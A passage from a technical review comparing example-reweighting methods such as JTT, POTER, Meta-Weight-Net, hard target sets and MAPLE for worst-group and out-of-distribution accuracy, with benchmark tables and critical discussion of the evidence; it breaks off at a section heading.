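| CelebA | 70 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 69.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 63.2 | 51.0 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
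| NICO++ | 3 | 35.0 | 30.6 | 25.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 64.2 |
| ImageNetBG | 0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Living17 | 0 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 27.7 |

Small differences between methods mean little here. MultiNLI's three classes are almost exactly the same size, so class reweighting should change almost nothing, yet it scores 2.2 points below ordinary training there. JTT's average also depends heavily on CheXpert. Without that dataset, JTT would average 1.5 points below ordinary training.

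In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues compared network types and pretraining methods, again choosing settings by worst-class accuracy. JTT's gain on CheXpert held up, but its loss on CivilComments was not consistent. On CheXpert, JTT beat ordinary training by between 2.5 and 29.1 points with all 11 combinations of image network and pretraining. On CivilComments, a standard BERT model scored 69.6% with JTT and 65.6% with ordinary training, the reverse of the main result. JTT also beat ordinary training with two of the four other text models and did worse with the other two.

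JTT scored much lower on Waterbirds than in the original paper (71.2% instead of 86.7%), and missing group labels do not explain the gap. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, JTT still reached only 72.0%. The training setup is a likelier cause, because the original image results relied on strong regularisation, while Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size of the image networks but not the regularisation strength.

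The search may also have disadvantaged JTT on CelebA. The first round took 20% to 80% of the training steps, which is more than two passes through CelebA at the batch sizes in the search. Liu and colleagues had found that a single pass worked best, and a longer first round leaves fewer of the unusual faces in the error set.

### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues sort the differences between training and test data into four types. They start by splitting an input into core features, which determine the label, and an attribute a, such as the background. The probability of label y then has three factors:

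P(y | input) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The evidence from the core features should hold in the test data too. The attribute factor and the class frequency P(y) may not.

Both factors are large in Waterbirds. Suppose an image has a land background and nothing is known about the bird. Land backgrounds are 19 times as common among landbirds (95%) as among waterbirds (5%), and landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds overall, so the odds that the bird is a landbird are 62 to 1. Class reweighting removes the factor of 3.3 but leaves the factor of 19.

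The four types are:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing. In MetaShift, for example, an indoor background suggests a cat.
- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others. Only 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs have a negation word.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others. In MIMICNotes, the rarer outcome accounts for about a tenth of the patients.
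- Unseen attributes: the test data have attributes, or combinations of attribute and label, that never occur in training. Yang and colleagues created such gaps in NICO++ by removing every combination with fewer than 75 images from the training set.

A dataset can have several of these at once. Waterbirds has the first three.

To see which types of shift balancing can help with, Yang and colleagues split each network into its feature layers and its final classifier. They trained each part either on ordinary data or on data balanced by group, or by class where they had no group labels. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets where each type of shift was dominant.

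| Type of shift | Balanced feature layers | Balanced final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing helped a great deal with spurious correlations and class imbalance, slightly with attribute imbalance, and not at all with unseen attributes. The last result is expected, because neither fixed nor learned weights can add examples that are missing from the training data. A target set that includes the missing group can change which training examples get the most weight, but the weighted loss still contains no examples from that group.

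Weighting can still help indirectly with a group missing from the training data if the data contain similar examples. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, modified CelebA so that blond men never wore glasses in the training and validation sets but always did in the test set. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 25.0%, while a method that learned to assign examples to groups and gave more weight to groups with high losses reached 76.7%. The training set did have blond men without glasses, and giving them more weight could make the model rely less on gender. The method also trained the network's features on the validation set, which may explain part of the gain.

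### How much of JTT's gain is class balancing

Upweighting the first model's errors mostly meant upweighting the rarer class on CivilComments and, to a lesser degree, on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues noted that three of JTT's four original datasets have very unequal classes. The exception is MultiNLI, where JTT helped least in the original paper and not at all in Idrissi and colleagues' re-run.

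The larger benchmark shows the same pattern. JTT's three biggest gains came on the three datasets with the most unequal classes, and class reweighting did at least as well as JTT on each of them. On the six datasets with a class imbalance of 20 points or less, JTT was 1.4 points worse than ordinary training on average, and its biggest gain on any of them was 0.6 points.

CheXpert is the clearest case because race and sex have almost no statistical association with the label. On the scale Yang and colleagues used, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association was below 0.001, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds. JTT's gain on CheXpert, its largest, therefore can't come from breaking a link between these attributes and the label. Class imbalance is the obvious explanation, since about nine in ten of the X-rays have the same label and class reweighting gained 32.0 points, compared with 18.7 for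 JTT.

Choosing λ by worst-class accuracy probably strengthens this effect, because it favours values that give high and similar accuracy across classes. The original experiments used worst-group accuracy, so the choice could also favour weights that weakened the spurious feature's influence.

JTT can also weaken a spurious feature when the classes are balanced, but on harder data it seems to need suitable validation groups to do so. Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with exactly equal classes and a spurious feature that agreed with the label in 87.5% of the training examples. On handwritten digits, where the spurious feature was the background colour, JTT raised AUC from 0.792 to 0.925 without any groups for tuning. On chest X-rays and online comments, it gained when the validation groups combined the label with the spurious feature. With classes as groups, it scored lower than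 ordinary training, with 0.734 against 0.740 on the X-rays and 0.776 against 0.805 on the comments.

How the classes are balanced also matters. Idrissi and colleagues also tried subsampling, which discards examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 67.5% with resampling and 51.2% with subsampling, even though both methods give the classes equal weight. The researchers suggest that subsampling discards too many examples from rare groups. On Waterbirds, for instance, it would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

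Higher worst-group accuracy can also come with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, across their models, it was associated with lower precision on the worst class. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 X-rays belong to the rare class. A model that classifies 42% of the rare class and 97% of the common class correctly has a precision of about 61% on the rare class. A model that classifies 75% of each class correctly has much higher worst-class accuracy, but its precision on the rare class is only 25%.

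### Comparisons with weights from a target set

In the benchmark, JTT has little advantage over ordinary training when group labels are unavailable, and balancing classes is usually better. The benchmark can't show whether learning a separate weight for each example would do better still, because none of its 20 methods does this. Group DRO learns weights for groups or classes, and the other weighting methods use fixed rules.

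Later work has only partly filled this gap. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares its method with the benchmark's baselines, including JTT, but that method does not learn example weights. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), Qiao, Wu and colleagues learn a weight for each example from a group-labelled target set, but they use the weights only to retrain the final layer.

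*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison with JTT. Its method, POTER, uses a target set with group labels to give each training example its own weight. POTER calculates the weights once, before training, so it doesn't adjust them based on the trained model's performance.

POTER first builds a reference set from the target examples, with most of the weight on rare groups. It then works out the cheapest way to turn the training data into the reference set, where the cost of matching two examples is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. Examples can only be matched within the same class. This calculation gives each training example i a score fᵢ, which says how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight. The weights are

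wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes them more unequal. A waterbird on land closely resembles the waterbirds in the reference set, so it has a low score and a high weight.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

POTER scores higher than JTT on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. POTER uses the group-labelled examples to calculate its weights, while JTT uses them only to choose settings. JTT's CivilComments result has no error bar and matches the original paper's worst-group and average accuracy exactly, so it is probably not from a new run. Ordinary training also scores far lower on Waterbirds and CelebA than it did when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it more thoroughly.

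The two methods also distribute weight similarly between groups. The average weights that Jo and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply that POTER gives about 12% of the total weight to waterbirds on land, 24% to landbirds on water, 41% to waterbirds on water and 23% to landbirds on land. JTT's shares in its original Waterbirds experiment were 16%, 23%, 48% and 13%, in the same order. If the weights account for POTER's lead, much of the benefit may come from how it weights images within each group. Among waterbirds on land, for example, the middle half of POTER's weights runs from 0.91 to 16.07 times the dataset average, whereas JTT gives each image either one copy or λ copies.

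## Margin weights against learned weights on image classification

Jain and colleagues compared fixed margin weights with learned weights on ordinary image classification, where the aim is high overall accuracy rather than high accuracy on the worst group. Across seven datasets, weighting the training images by their first-round margins lowered accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points relative to ordinary training. Learned weights raised accuracy by 1.12 points when the target set held the images with the lowest first-round margins, and lowered it by 0.47 points when the target set held those with the highest.

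### The margin-weighting control

The control uses the weights that Wang and colleagues designed for adversarial training, w = sigmoid(−γ(margin − β)). Jain and colleagues trained a first model in the ordinary way, used its margins to weight each training image, and trained a second classifier from scratch on the weighted loss.

In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the weights did not improve accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it from 84.9% to 84.5% when added to standard adversarial training, and from 84.0% to 81.8% when added to TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in predictions under perturbation. On images perturbed by AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, the weights lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 44.2% with standard adversarial training but raised it from 48.1% to 50.6% with TRADES.

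The weights also depend heavily on γ and β, and Jain and colleagues do not report the values they used. Wang and colleagues used two settings, which give these weights before rescaling:

| Margin | γ = 2, β = 0 | γ = 10, β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9 (confidently right) | 0.14 | 0.0000008 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 (confidently wrong) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

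With γ = 2, an image misclassified with high confidence gets six times the weight of one classified correctly with high confidence. With γ = 10, it gets more than a million times the weight, which is close to training on the errors alone.

Either setting could also end up close to equal weighting. A large network trained for 100 epochs, as here, often fits nearly all of its training images with margins near +1, and images with the same margin get the same weight. If that happened, the second round nearly repeated the first, which would explain why the control's results are so close to those of ordinary training.

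### Meta-Weight-Net

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019), one of the learned methods in the comparison, also bases its weights on a measure of hardness, each example's current loss. A small network with one hidden layer takes this loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The one-step gradient rule adjusts the network so that training on the weighted examples lowers the loss on a target set.

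A single curve maps each example's loss to its weight, so examples with the same loss always get the same weight. But the curve can take almost any shape. In the experiments of Shu and colleagues, the weight rose with the loss when some classes were rare and fell with the loss when many labels were wrong. On a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, it first rose and then fell, so moderately hard examples got the most weight.

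On clean data with balanced classes, Meta-Weight-Net was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. It reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, while ordinary training reached 95.6% and 80.0%. Learning a separate weight for each example with the one-step rule was less accurate still, at 92.4% and 73.0%.

Meta-Weight-Net helped when the classes were unbalanced. With 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, and ten target images per class, it raised accuracy from 70.4% to 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 42.1% on CIFAR-100. Simpler methods came close. Fixed weights based on class frequency reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning an ordinary model on the target images reached 41.8% on CIFAR-100. When Shu and colleagues increased the ratio to 200, the smallest CIFAR-100 class had only two training images, compared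 with ten in the target set. Fine-tuning then did slightly better than Meta-Weight-Net (38.2% against 37.9%).

### Easy, random and hard target sets

Jain and colleagues also trained a network to set the weights, but gave it the image instead of the loss. It had the same architecture as the classifier and started from pretrained features. Their main idea was to choose the target set deliberately, with a procedure that trains twice:

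1. Train a first model by ordinary training, and compute the margin of every image in the pooled training and validation data.
2. Move the images with the lowest margins, typically about a tenth of the data, into the target set.
3. Train a second classifier on the remaining images, with weights learned to lower its loss on the target set.

This gives the hard target set. For comparison, they built an easy target set from the images with the highest margins and a random one from images picked regardless of margin.

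In the end-to-end version, a third network, called the splitter, picks the target set while the classifier trains. Write S for the target set and θ\*(w, S) for the model that minimises the weighted loss on the images outside S. The aim is then

max over S, min over w, of Σ ℓᵢ(θ\*(w, S)), with i running over S and S limited to a tenth of the data.

The splitter is trained to pick images that the classifier gets wrong, and the weight network is trained to lower the loss on them. Training starts with 25 epochs on a random split. After that, the splitter and the weight network each update once for every five updates of the classifier. Two penalties keep the target set near its intended size and its mix of labels close to that of the training set.

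Jain and colleagues report that the end-to-end version took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training. Meta-Weight-Net took 1.4 times as long, and the hard target set took 2.4 times as long because it needs a complete first round.

### Accuracy on seven datasets

ImageNet-1K has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 of those classes. In three other datasets, the classes are similar types of aircraft, cars or pets. The retinopathy dataset consists of retina scans. All figures are test accuracy in per cent.

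| Dataset | Ordinary training | Margin weights | Meta-Weight-Net | Easy target | Random target | Hard target | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.45 | 79.22 | 79.13 | 79.13 | 80.02 | 81.17 | 81.42 |
| Aircraft | 80.22 | 80.12 | 80.11 | 80.87 | 80.69 | 81.28 | 81.78 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.32 | 80.67 | 80.11 | 80.22 | 81.35 | 82.23 | 82.47 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.91 | 86.34 | 86.78 | 86.82 | 87.62 | 87.95 | 87.67 |
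| ImageNet-1K | 75.65 | 75.23 | 75.12 | 74.17 | 74.88 | 76.26 | 76.61 |
| Oxford pets | 92.33 | 92.18 | 92.04 | 91.15 | 92.38 | 92.72 | 93.09 |
| Retinopathy | 90.65 | 90.80 | 90.72 | 89.86 | 91.00 | 91.78 | 91.89 |
| Average difference from ordinary training | – | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.47 | +0.34 | +1.12 | +1.34 |

The hard target set and the end-to-end version beat ordinary training on all seven datasets. Margin weights did worse than ordinary training on five of them, by at most 0.57 points, and slightly better on the other two. This is evidence that margin weights did not help, but not that they did harm.

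The hard target set also did best with ViT-B/16, a stronger, pretrained network. On ImageNet-1K, ordinary training reached 84.11% accuracy, the easy target set 83.17%, the random one 83.87% and the hard one 85.09%. Meta-Weight-Net reached 84.02% and the end-to-end version 84.94%.

Another experiment used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest. The end-to-end version reached 42.3%, and the best of three other learned-weight methods reached 40.4%. Jain and colleagues did not include ordinary training or simple class balancing in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires learned weights.

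### Test data from new sources

They also ran four out-of-distribution tests. Camelyon has tissue slides from hospitals absent from training, and iWildCam has wildlife photographs from new camera locations. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ResNet models misclassified them. For retinopathy, they trained on scans from US hospitals and tested on scans from a different country.

| Test | Ordinary training | Margin weights | Meta-Weight-Net | Easy target | Random target | Hard target | End-to-end |
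|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 70.22 | 70.46 | 70.06 | 70.13 | 70.22 | 71.06 | 71.43 |
| iWildCam | 71.32 | 71.40 | 71.02 | 72.12 | 71.46 | 72.56 | 72.68 |
| ImageNet-A | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Retinopathy, new country | 86.1 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Average difference from ordinary training | – | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The Camelyon gains are weak evidence by themselves. When Koh and colleagues repeated ordinary training on that dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, about five times the end-to-end version's gain of 1.2 points. The hard target set's gain of 0.3 points on ImageNet-A is about 22 of 7,500 images, and the retinopathy gain of 0.8 points is about 24 of roughly 3,000 images.

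The gains on iWildCam are larger, but Jain and colleagues measured them in plain accuracy. Koh and colleagues used macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. A method can raise accuracy by recognising common species better and still leave macro F1 unchanged.

Even small improvements on these tests would be notable, because weighting by source had not helped. Koh and colleagues tried group DRO with hospitals or camera locations as the groups. It scored 68.4% on Camelyon, against 70.3% for ordinary training, and its macro F1 on iWildCam was 23.9, against 31.0.

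### Same margins, different use

Bad margins can't be the whole reason the control failed, because the hard target set uses margins from the same kind of first-round model, but in a different way.

Margin weighting gives the images with the lowest margins the most influence on the training loss. Using a hard target set keeps those images out of the training loss, so the classifier never fits them directly. They affect the classifier only by changing the weights on the remaining images. This makes it harder for the classifier to improve its score by memorising an odd image, because it has to learn something from other images that carries over to that one.

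The hard target set also depends only on the order of the margins. If an overconfident first model gives one image a margin of 0.99 and another 0.999, the image with the 0.99 margin still counts as harder. Wang and colleagues' formula would give the two images almost equal weights.

Learning the weights also does not explain the gain on its own. Meta-Weight-Net and the version with an easy target set both learned their weights, yet each did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven datasets. A random target set gave a small gain on familiar data and none on new sources. Replacing it with a hard target set added about 0.8 points in both settings.

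Under the gradient rule, an easy target set probably works badly because the classifier soon handles its images well, and their gradient then has little effect on the weights. Zhang and colleagues identified this weakness with mislabelled data.

However, a harder target set does not always work better. In one variant, Jain and colleagues limited the target set to images that the first model had misclassified, which amounts to using JTT's error set as the target. This variant fell short of the end-to-end version by 0.7% on ImageNet-100 and retinopathy, 0.9% on iWildCam and 1.5% on CIFAR-100. That leaves little or no advantage over a random target set on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100. The best target set seems to include images that the first model classified correctly by a narrow margin.

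The result has another possible explanation. Moving the hardest tenth of the images into the target set removes them from the training set, and leaving out mislabelled or unrecognisable images might help by itself. Ordinary training on the same reduced set would test this, but Jain and colleagues don't report trying it.

Another of their baselines, BiLAW, feeds the margin to a learned weighting network. It gained 0.30 points on average over the seven datasets, so learning to turn margins into weights may be slightly better than using a fixed formula. MAPLE, which learns a separate weight for each example, gained 0.40 points. Both gains are well below that of the hard target set.

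### How strong the evidence is

Jain and colleagues discuss JTT as a similar method but did not run it. They also did not measure worst-group accuracy, which Liu and colleagues used to tune and evaluate JTT. The 2024 results therefore don't contradict JTT's gains on Waterbirds.

The main accuracy tables have no error bars, although the supplement mentions five evaluations for estimating variance. Two studies of random seeds give a rough idea of the noise on ImageNet-1K. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.1 points over 100 seeds. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a similar standard deviation for pretrained networks, and a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds. The hard target set's gain of 0.61 points and the margin weights' loss of 0.42 are both several times the standard deviation, so the choice of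 seed is unlikely to explain them.

Differences in training procedure could be a bigger problem. *ResNet strikes back* raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4% by changing only the training procedure. That 4.3-point gain is seven times the gain from the hard target set. The ordinary model in the 2024 study reached 75.65%, which is close to the older figure. The ViT result is somewhat reassuring, because the hard target set still gained about a point over a much stronger baseline.

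On the smaller datasets, many of the gaps come to only a few images. The Oxford pets test set has about 3,700 images, so the margin weights' loss of 0.15 points there amounts to five or six images.

The hard target set beat ordinary training in all 11 comparisons. This consistency is better evidence than any single gap, because chance alone would rarely produce it. However, it could also come from two systematic advantages of the learned-weight versions: they had a pretrained weight network, and the target images influenced their training, whereas ordinary training used its validation images only to choose settings. The version with a random target set had both advantages too, so the gap of about 0.8 points between the random and hard target sets is the fairest estimate of what choosing hard images adds.

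### The theorem on worst-case training

Jain and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for hard target sets. They prove that with unlimited data, the end-to-end problem becomes equivalent to

max over S, min over θ, of Σ ℓᵢ(θ), with i running over S and S containing a fixed fraction δ of the data.

This means finding the part of the data that is hardest even for a model fitted to it, then fitting a model to that part. CVaR training reverses the order by minimising the loss on whichever examples are worst for the current model. For neural networks, the two orders may produce different models.

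The proof treats two cases. In the first, the training and target distributions cover the same examples, and the standard argument for weighting holds. Each training example can be weighted by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution, which makes the weighted training loss equal to the target loss.

In the second case, the two parts do not overlap, so no weights can turn one into the other. Jain and colleagues set every weight to one and assume that the model can represent any function, so a single model can be optimal on both parts. This case is more relevant because the splitter is meant to put different examples in different parts.

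The training loss does not distinguish the model that the proof needs from other models. If the training part contains only photographs and the target part only sketches, an unrestricted model can fit the photographs perfectly and label the sketches in any way. The proof picks a model that also labels the sketches correctly, but models that mislabel them can have the same training loss. The weights play no part in the proof either, because they are all equal, as in ordinary training.

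Worst-case training also loses much of its purpose if the model is assumed to be unrestricted. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied training against the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. They proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, this can lead to the same predictions as the best classifier for the original training distribution, which is also what ordinary training aims for.

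A classifier that gets 4% of all examples wrong gets 40% of its worst tenth wrong, and one that gets 3% wrong gets 30% of its worst tenth wrong. The same classifier is therefore better whether we measure error overall or on the worst tenth. Once the overall error rate reaches 10%, the worst tenth is all errors and no longer distinguishes between classifiers.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for limited models, any solution of worst-case training in binary classification also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. The theorem does not rule out a benefit from hard target sets on real data, but the measured gains must come from something it leaves out, such as limited data or the way networks learn.

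### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as target sets

The target set can come from outside the training data. Jain and colleagues also used part of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, as the target set and tested on another part. They did the same with ImageNet-A and a larger network. As a control, they added the extra images to the training set and trained normally.

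| Method | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-R (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-152) | ImageNet-A (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.65% | 46.1% | 77.31% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary training with the extra images added | 74.89% | 47.4% | 77.08% | 6.6% |
| Learned weights with the extra images as target | 76.14% | 49.1% | 78.12% | 7.9% |

Using the extra images as a target set worked better than training on them, both on the unusual images and on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This comparison is a useful control because ordinary training also has access to the extra images.

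It is still a weak version of ordinary training, because ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, which would make up at most about 2% of the combined training set. Jain and colleagues did not report giving these images more weight or fine-tuning on them afterwards, although fine-tuning had recovered much of the benefit of learned weights in some of the earlier CIFAR experiments. The classifier scored 7.9% on ImageNet-A, so it still got more than nine in ten of those images wrong.

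### Later work on learned weights and hard targets

Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, investigated why learned weights often disappoint. Part of the answer lies in how examples compete for weight. Let aᵢ measure how well the gradient of training example i agrees with that of the target set, let ā be the weighted average of these values over the batch, and let W be the sum of the weights. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to

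(aᵢ − ā) / W.

An example gains weight only if its agreement with the target set is above the current average. As the best examples gain weight, they raise the average, and more of the others start to lose weight. Du and colleagues proved that if the agreement values stayed constant, a single example would end up with all the weight.

Real training does not go that far, because an example's gradient shrinks as the classifier learns that example. But in the experiments, one example in a batch of 64 or 256 could take 5% to 25% of the total weight, so the updates to the weighting network depended heavily on which examples were in the batch. The signal-to-noise ratio of these updates was roughly a tenth of that of the classifier's updates, and larger batches improved it.

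The other obstacle was the information available to the weighting network. Du and colleagues tested different inputs and batch sizes on four image benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, after adding about as many synthetic images as there were real ones.

| Method | Batch size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | – | 68.26% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 64 | 68.84% |
| Learned weights from raw images | 1,024 | 68.20% |
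| Learned weights from the current loss | 1,024 | 69.85% |
| Learned weights from the classifier's features | 1,024 | 71.77% |
| Learned weights from a set of designed features | 64 | 70.96% |
| Learned weights from a set of designed features | 1,024 | 73.75% |

The designed features include distances to other training and target images, and measures of hardness from a first round of ordinary training, such as how often the model misclassified an example it had previously got right. When Du and colleagues used two such measures as fixed weights, average accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.5 points. As with the margins in the 2024 study, first-round hardness did not work as a weight but formed part of a learned method that did well. Du and colleagues did not test how much these measures contribute to the full set of features.

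Their best fixed rule scored the training images with an auxiliary classifier and kept the ones that scored well. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points when the classifier was trained on the target data, nearly half the gain of the best learned method, but fell by 5.4 points when it was trained on the training data. Much of the benefit of learned weights may therefore come from access to the target data, which had the same distribution as the test data in these experiments.

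In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested hard target sets on worst-group accuracy, which the 2024 study left out. Their target set contains the validation images with the highest loss in each class, and they update it as the classifier changes. They keep the feature extractor fixed and, instead of learning weights for the training images, alter the feature vectors of a small set of them so that a final classifier trained on those vectors does well on the target set.

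Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 30.6% to 89.2% on CelebA. Both final scores are higher than JTT's original ones, but the CelebA scores are not directly comparable because Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained on a subset of about 48,500 faces, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Refitting the final classifier directly on balanced validation data reached 92.3% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, so concentrating on hard images added only about one percentage point.

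On fine-grained recognition, which is closer to the 2024 experiments, the results were mixed. The best version of *HSFM* raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% on Stanford Cars but lowered it from 75.0% to 72.9% on a dataset of 200 bird species. On a flower dataset, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 97.3%, but the validation set there is as large as the training set, and refitting the final classifier on the validation data had already raised it to 96.0%.

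Neither of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison of easy, random and hard target sets for learned weights. *LiLAW* (2025) describes Jain and colleagues' method as a way to learn weights without a fixed, clean target set. It also notes that some work recommending more weight on hard examples assumes noise-free training data. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that choosing low-margin images is not competitive when many labels are wrong.

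## Learning a weight for every example: MAPLE on Waterbirds and CelebA

*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAPLE, which learns a separate weight for every training image. MAPLE's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. The lead is large, but it could come from the individual weights, from the total weight each group ends up with, or from MAPLE's extra use of the validation set.

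### How MAPLE finds the weights

1. Give every training image a weight of 1.
2. Train a new network on the weighted training data.
3. Measure a worst-case criterion on the target set. For Waterbirds and CelebA this is CVaR at 20%, the average loss on the fifth of the target images with the highest loss.
4. Estimate how the criterion would change if each weight rose slightly, looking back only through the last training step.
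5. Adjust the weights, set negative ones to zero, and return to step 2 with a new network.

MAPLE then uses the final weights in ordinary weighted training. Zhou and colleagues ran the cycle 50 times on Waterbirds and 100 times on CelebA. They describe each network as starting from random parameters and training to convergence, but training lasted only three epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. Three epochs are too few to learn to recognise birds from random parameters, so the networks probably started from pretrained features.

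Step 4 uses the same dot product of gradients as Ren and colleagues' one-step rule. That rule computes new weights for every batch and uses them once, whereas MAPLE stores one weight per image and adjusts it after each training run.

Qiao and colleagues criticise the shortcut in step 4 because it ignores the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the trained parameters would move. They tested the shortcut and the exact calculation within their own reweighting method, using coloured digits and a network of about 5,000 parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with the exact calculation, 91.9% with the shortcut and 81.2% with ordinary training. The exact calculation took almost ten times as long as the shortcut, and would take 18 hours for a single update of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

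The worst-case criterion matters most when the target set is as skewed as the training data. In the earlier toy case, with 95 landbirds on land for every 5 on water in both sets, the one-step rule gave the landbirds on water 9% of the weight. CVaR at 20% averages the loss over only the worst fifth of the target set, which here contains all 5 landbirds on water and 15 of the others. Using it instead of the average loss raises the weight of the landbirds on water to about 40%, without group labels.

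MAPLE can optionally drop images. It learns a probability of keeping each image along with the weights, holds the sum of the probabilities fixed, and trains each cycle on a random draw. Dropping images reduced the search on Waterbirds from 8.43 to 6.74 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues also expected it to remove noisy images, but they did not compare accuracy with and without it.

### Results with CVaR

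Worst-group accuracy comes first, with average accuracy in brackets, all in per cent.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR applied directly | No | 75.9 (96.0) | 64.4 (82.4) |
| JTT | No | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) |
| MAPLE | No | 91.7 (92.9) | 88.0 (89.0) |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 (92.2) | 83.3 (89.3) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) |

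MAPLE's lead over JTT on Waterbirds is several times the sampling error of 1 to 2 points, but its 0.3-point lead over group DRO there is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The JTT scores exactly match those in the original JTT paper, so they probably don't come from a new run. MAPLE would still lead the better-tuned ordinary training of Idrissi and colleagues by 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 8.3 on CelebA. When Qiao and colleagues ran MAPLE on text, it had no clear lead over JTT.

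CVaR worked much better as a criterion for choosing weights than as a training loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A large network can bring the loss on its worst training examples close to zero by memorising them while still relying on the background, but this doesn't lower its loss on held-out images. However, MAPLE also uses held-out data that direct CVaR training does not.

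### Results with an invariance criterion

MAPLE can use other criteria. Zhou and colleagues tried two from invariant risk minimisation, which assumes that the training data come from several known environments where the spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees. One criterion, IRMv1, adds a penalty for each environment:

Σₑ [Lₑ + λ‖gradient of Lₑ with respect to the final classifier‖²],

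where Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. The penalty is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in any environment. The other criterion, REx, penalises differences in loss between environments.

Each CIFARMNIST image combines a CIFAR photograph with a handwritten digit. The label depends on the photograph, and the spurious feature is the digit, which agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in testing. ColoredObject is set up the same way, with objects on coloured backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy with a ResNet-18.

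| Method | ColoredObject | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 applied directly | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| MAPLE with IRMv1 | 87.4% | 82.9% |
| REx applied directly | 73.8% | 50.1% |
| MAPLE with REx | 86.9% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training without the spurious feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

These results are better evidence for the method than those on Waterbirds, because the target set was a tenth of the training data and so had no extra examples that broke the spurious link. MAPLE nearly matched training on data without the spurious feature, but it required an environment label for each target example.

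### The learned weights on CelebA

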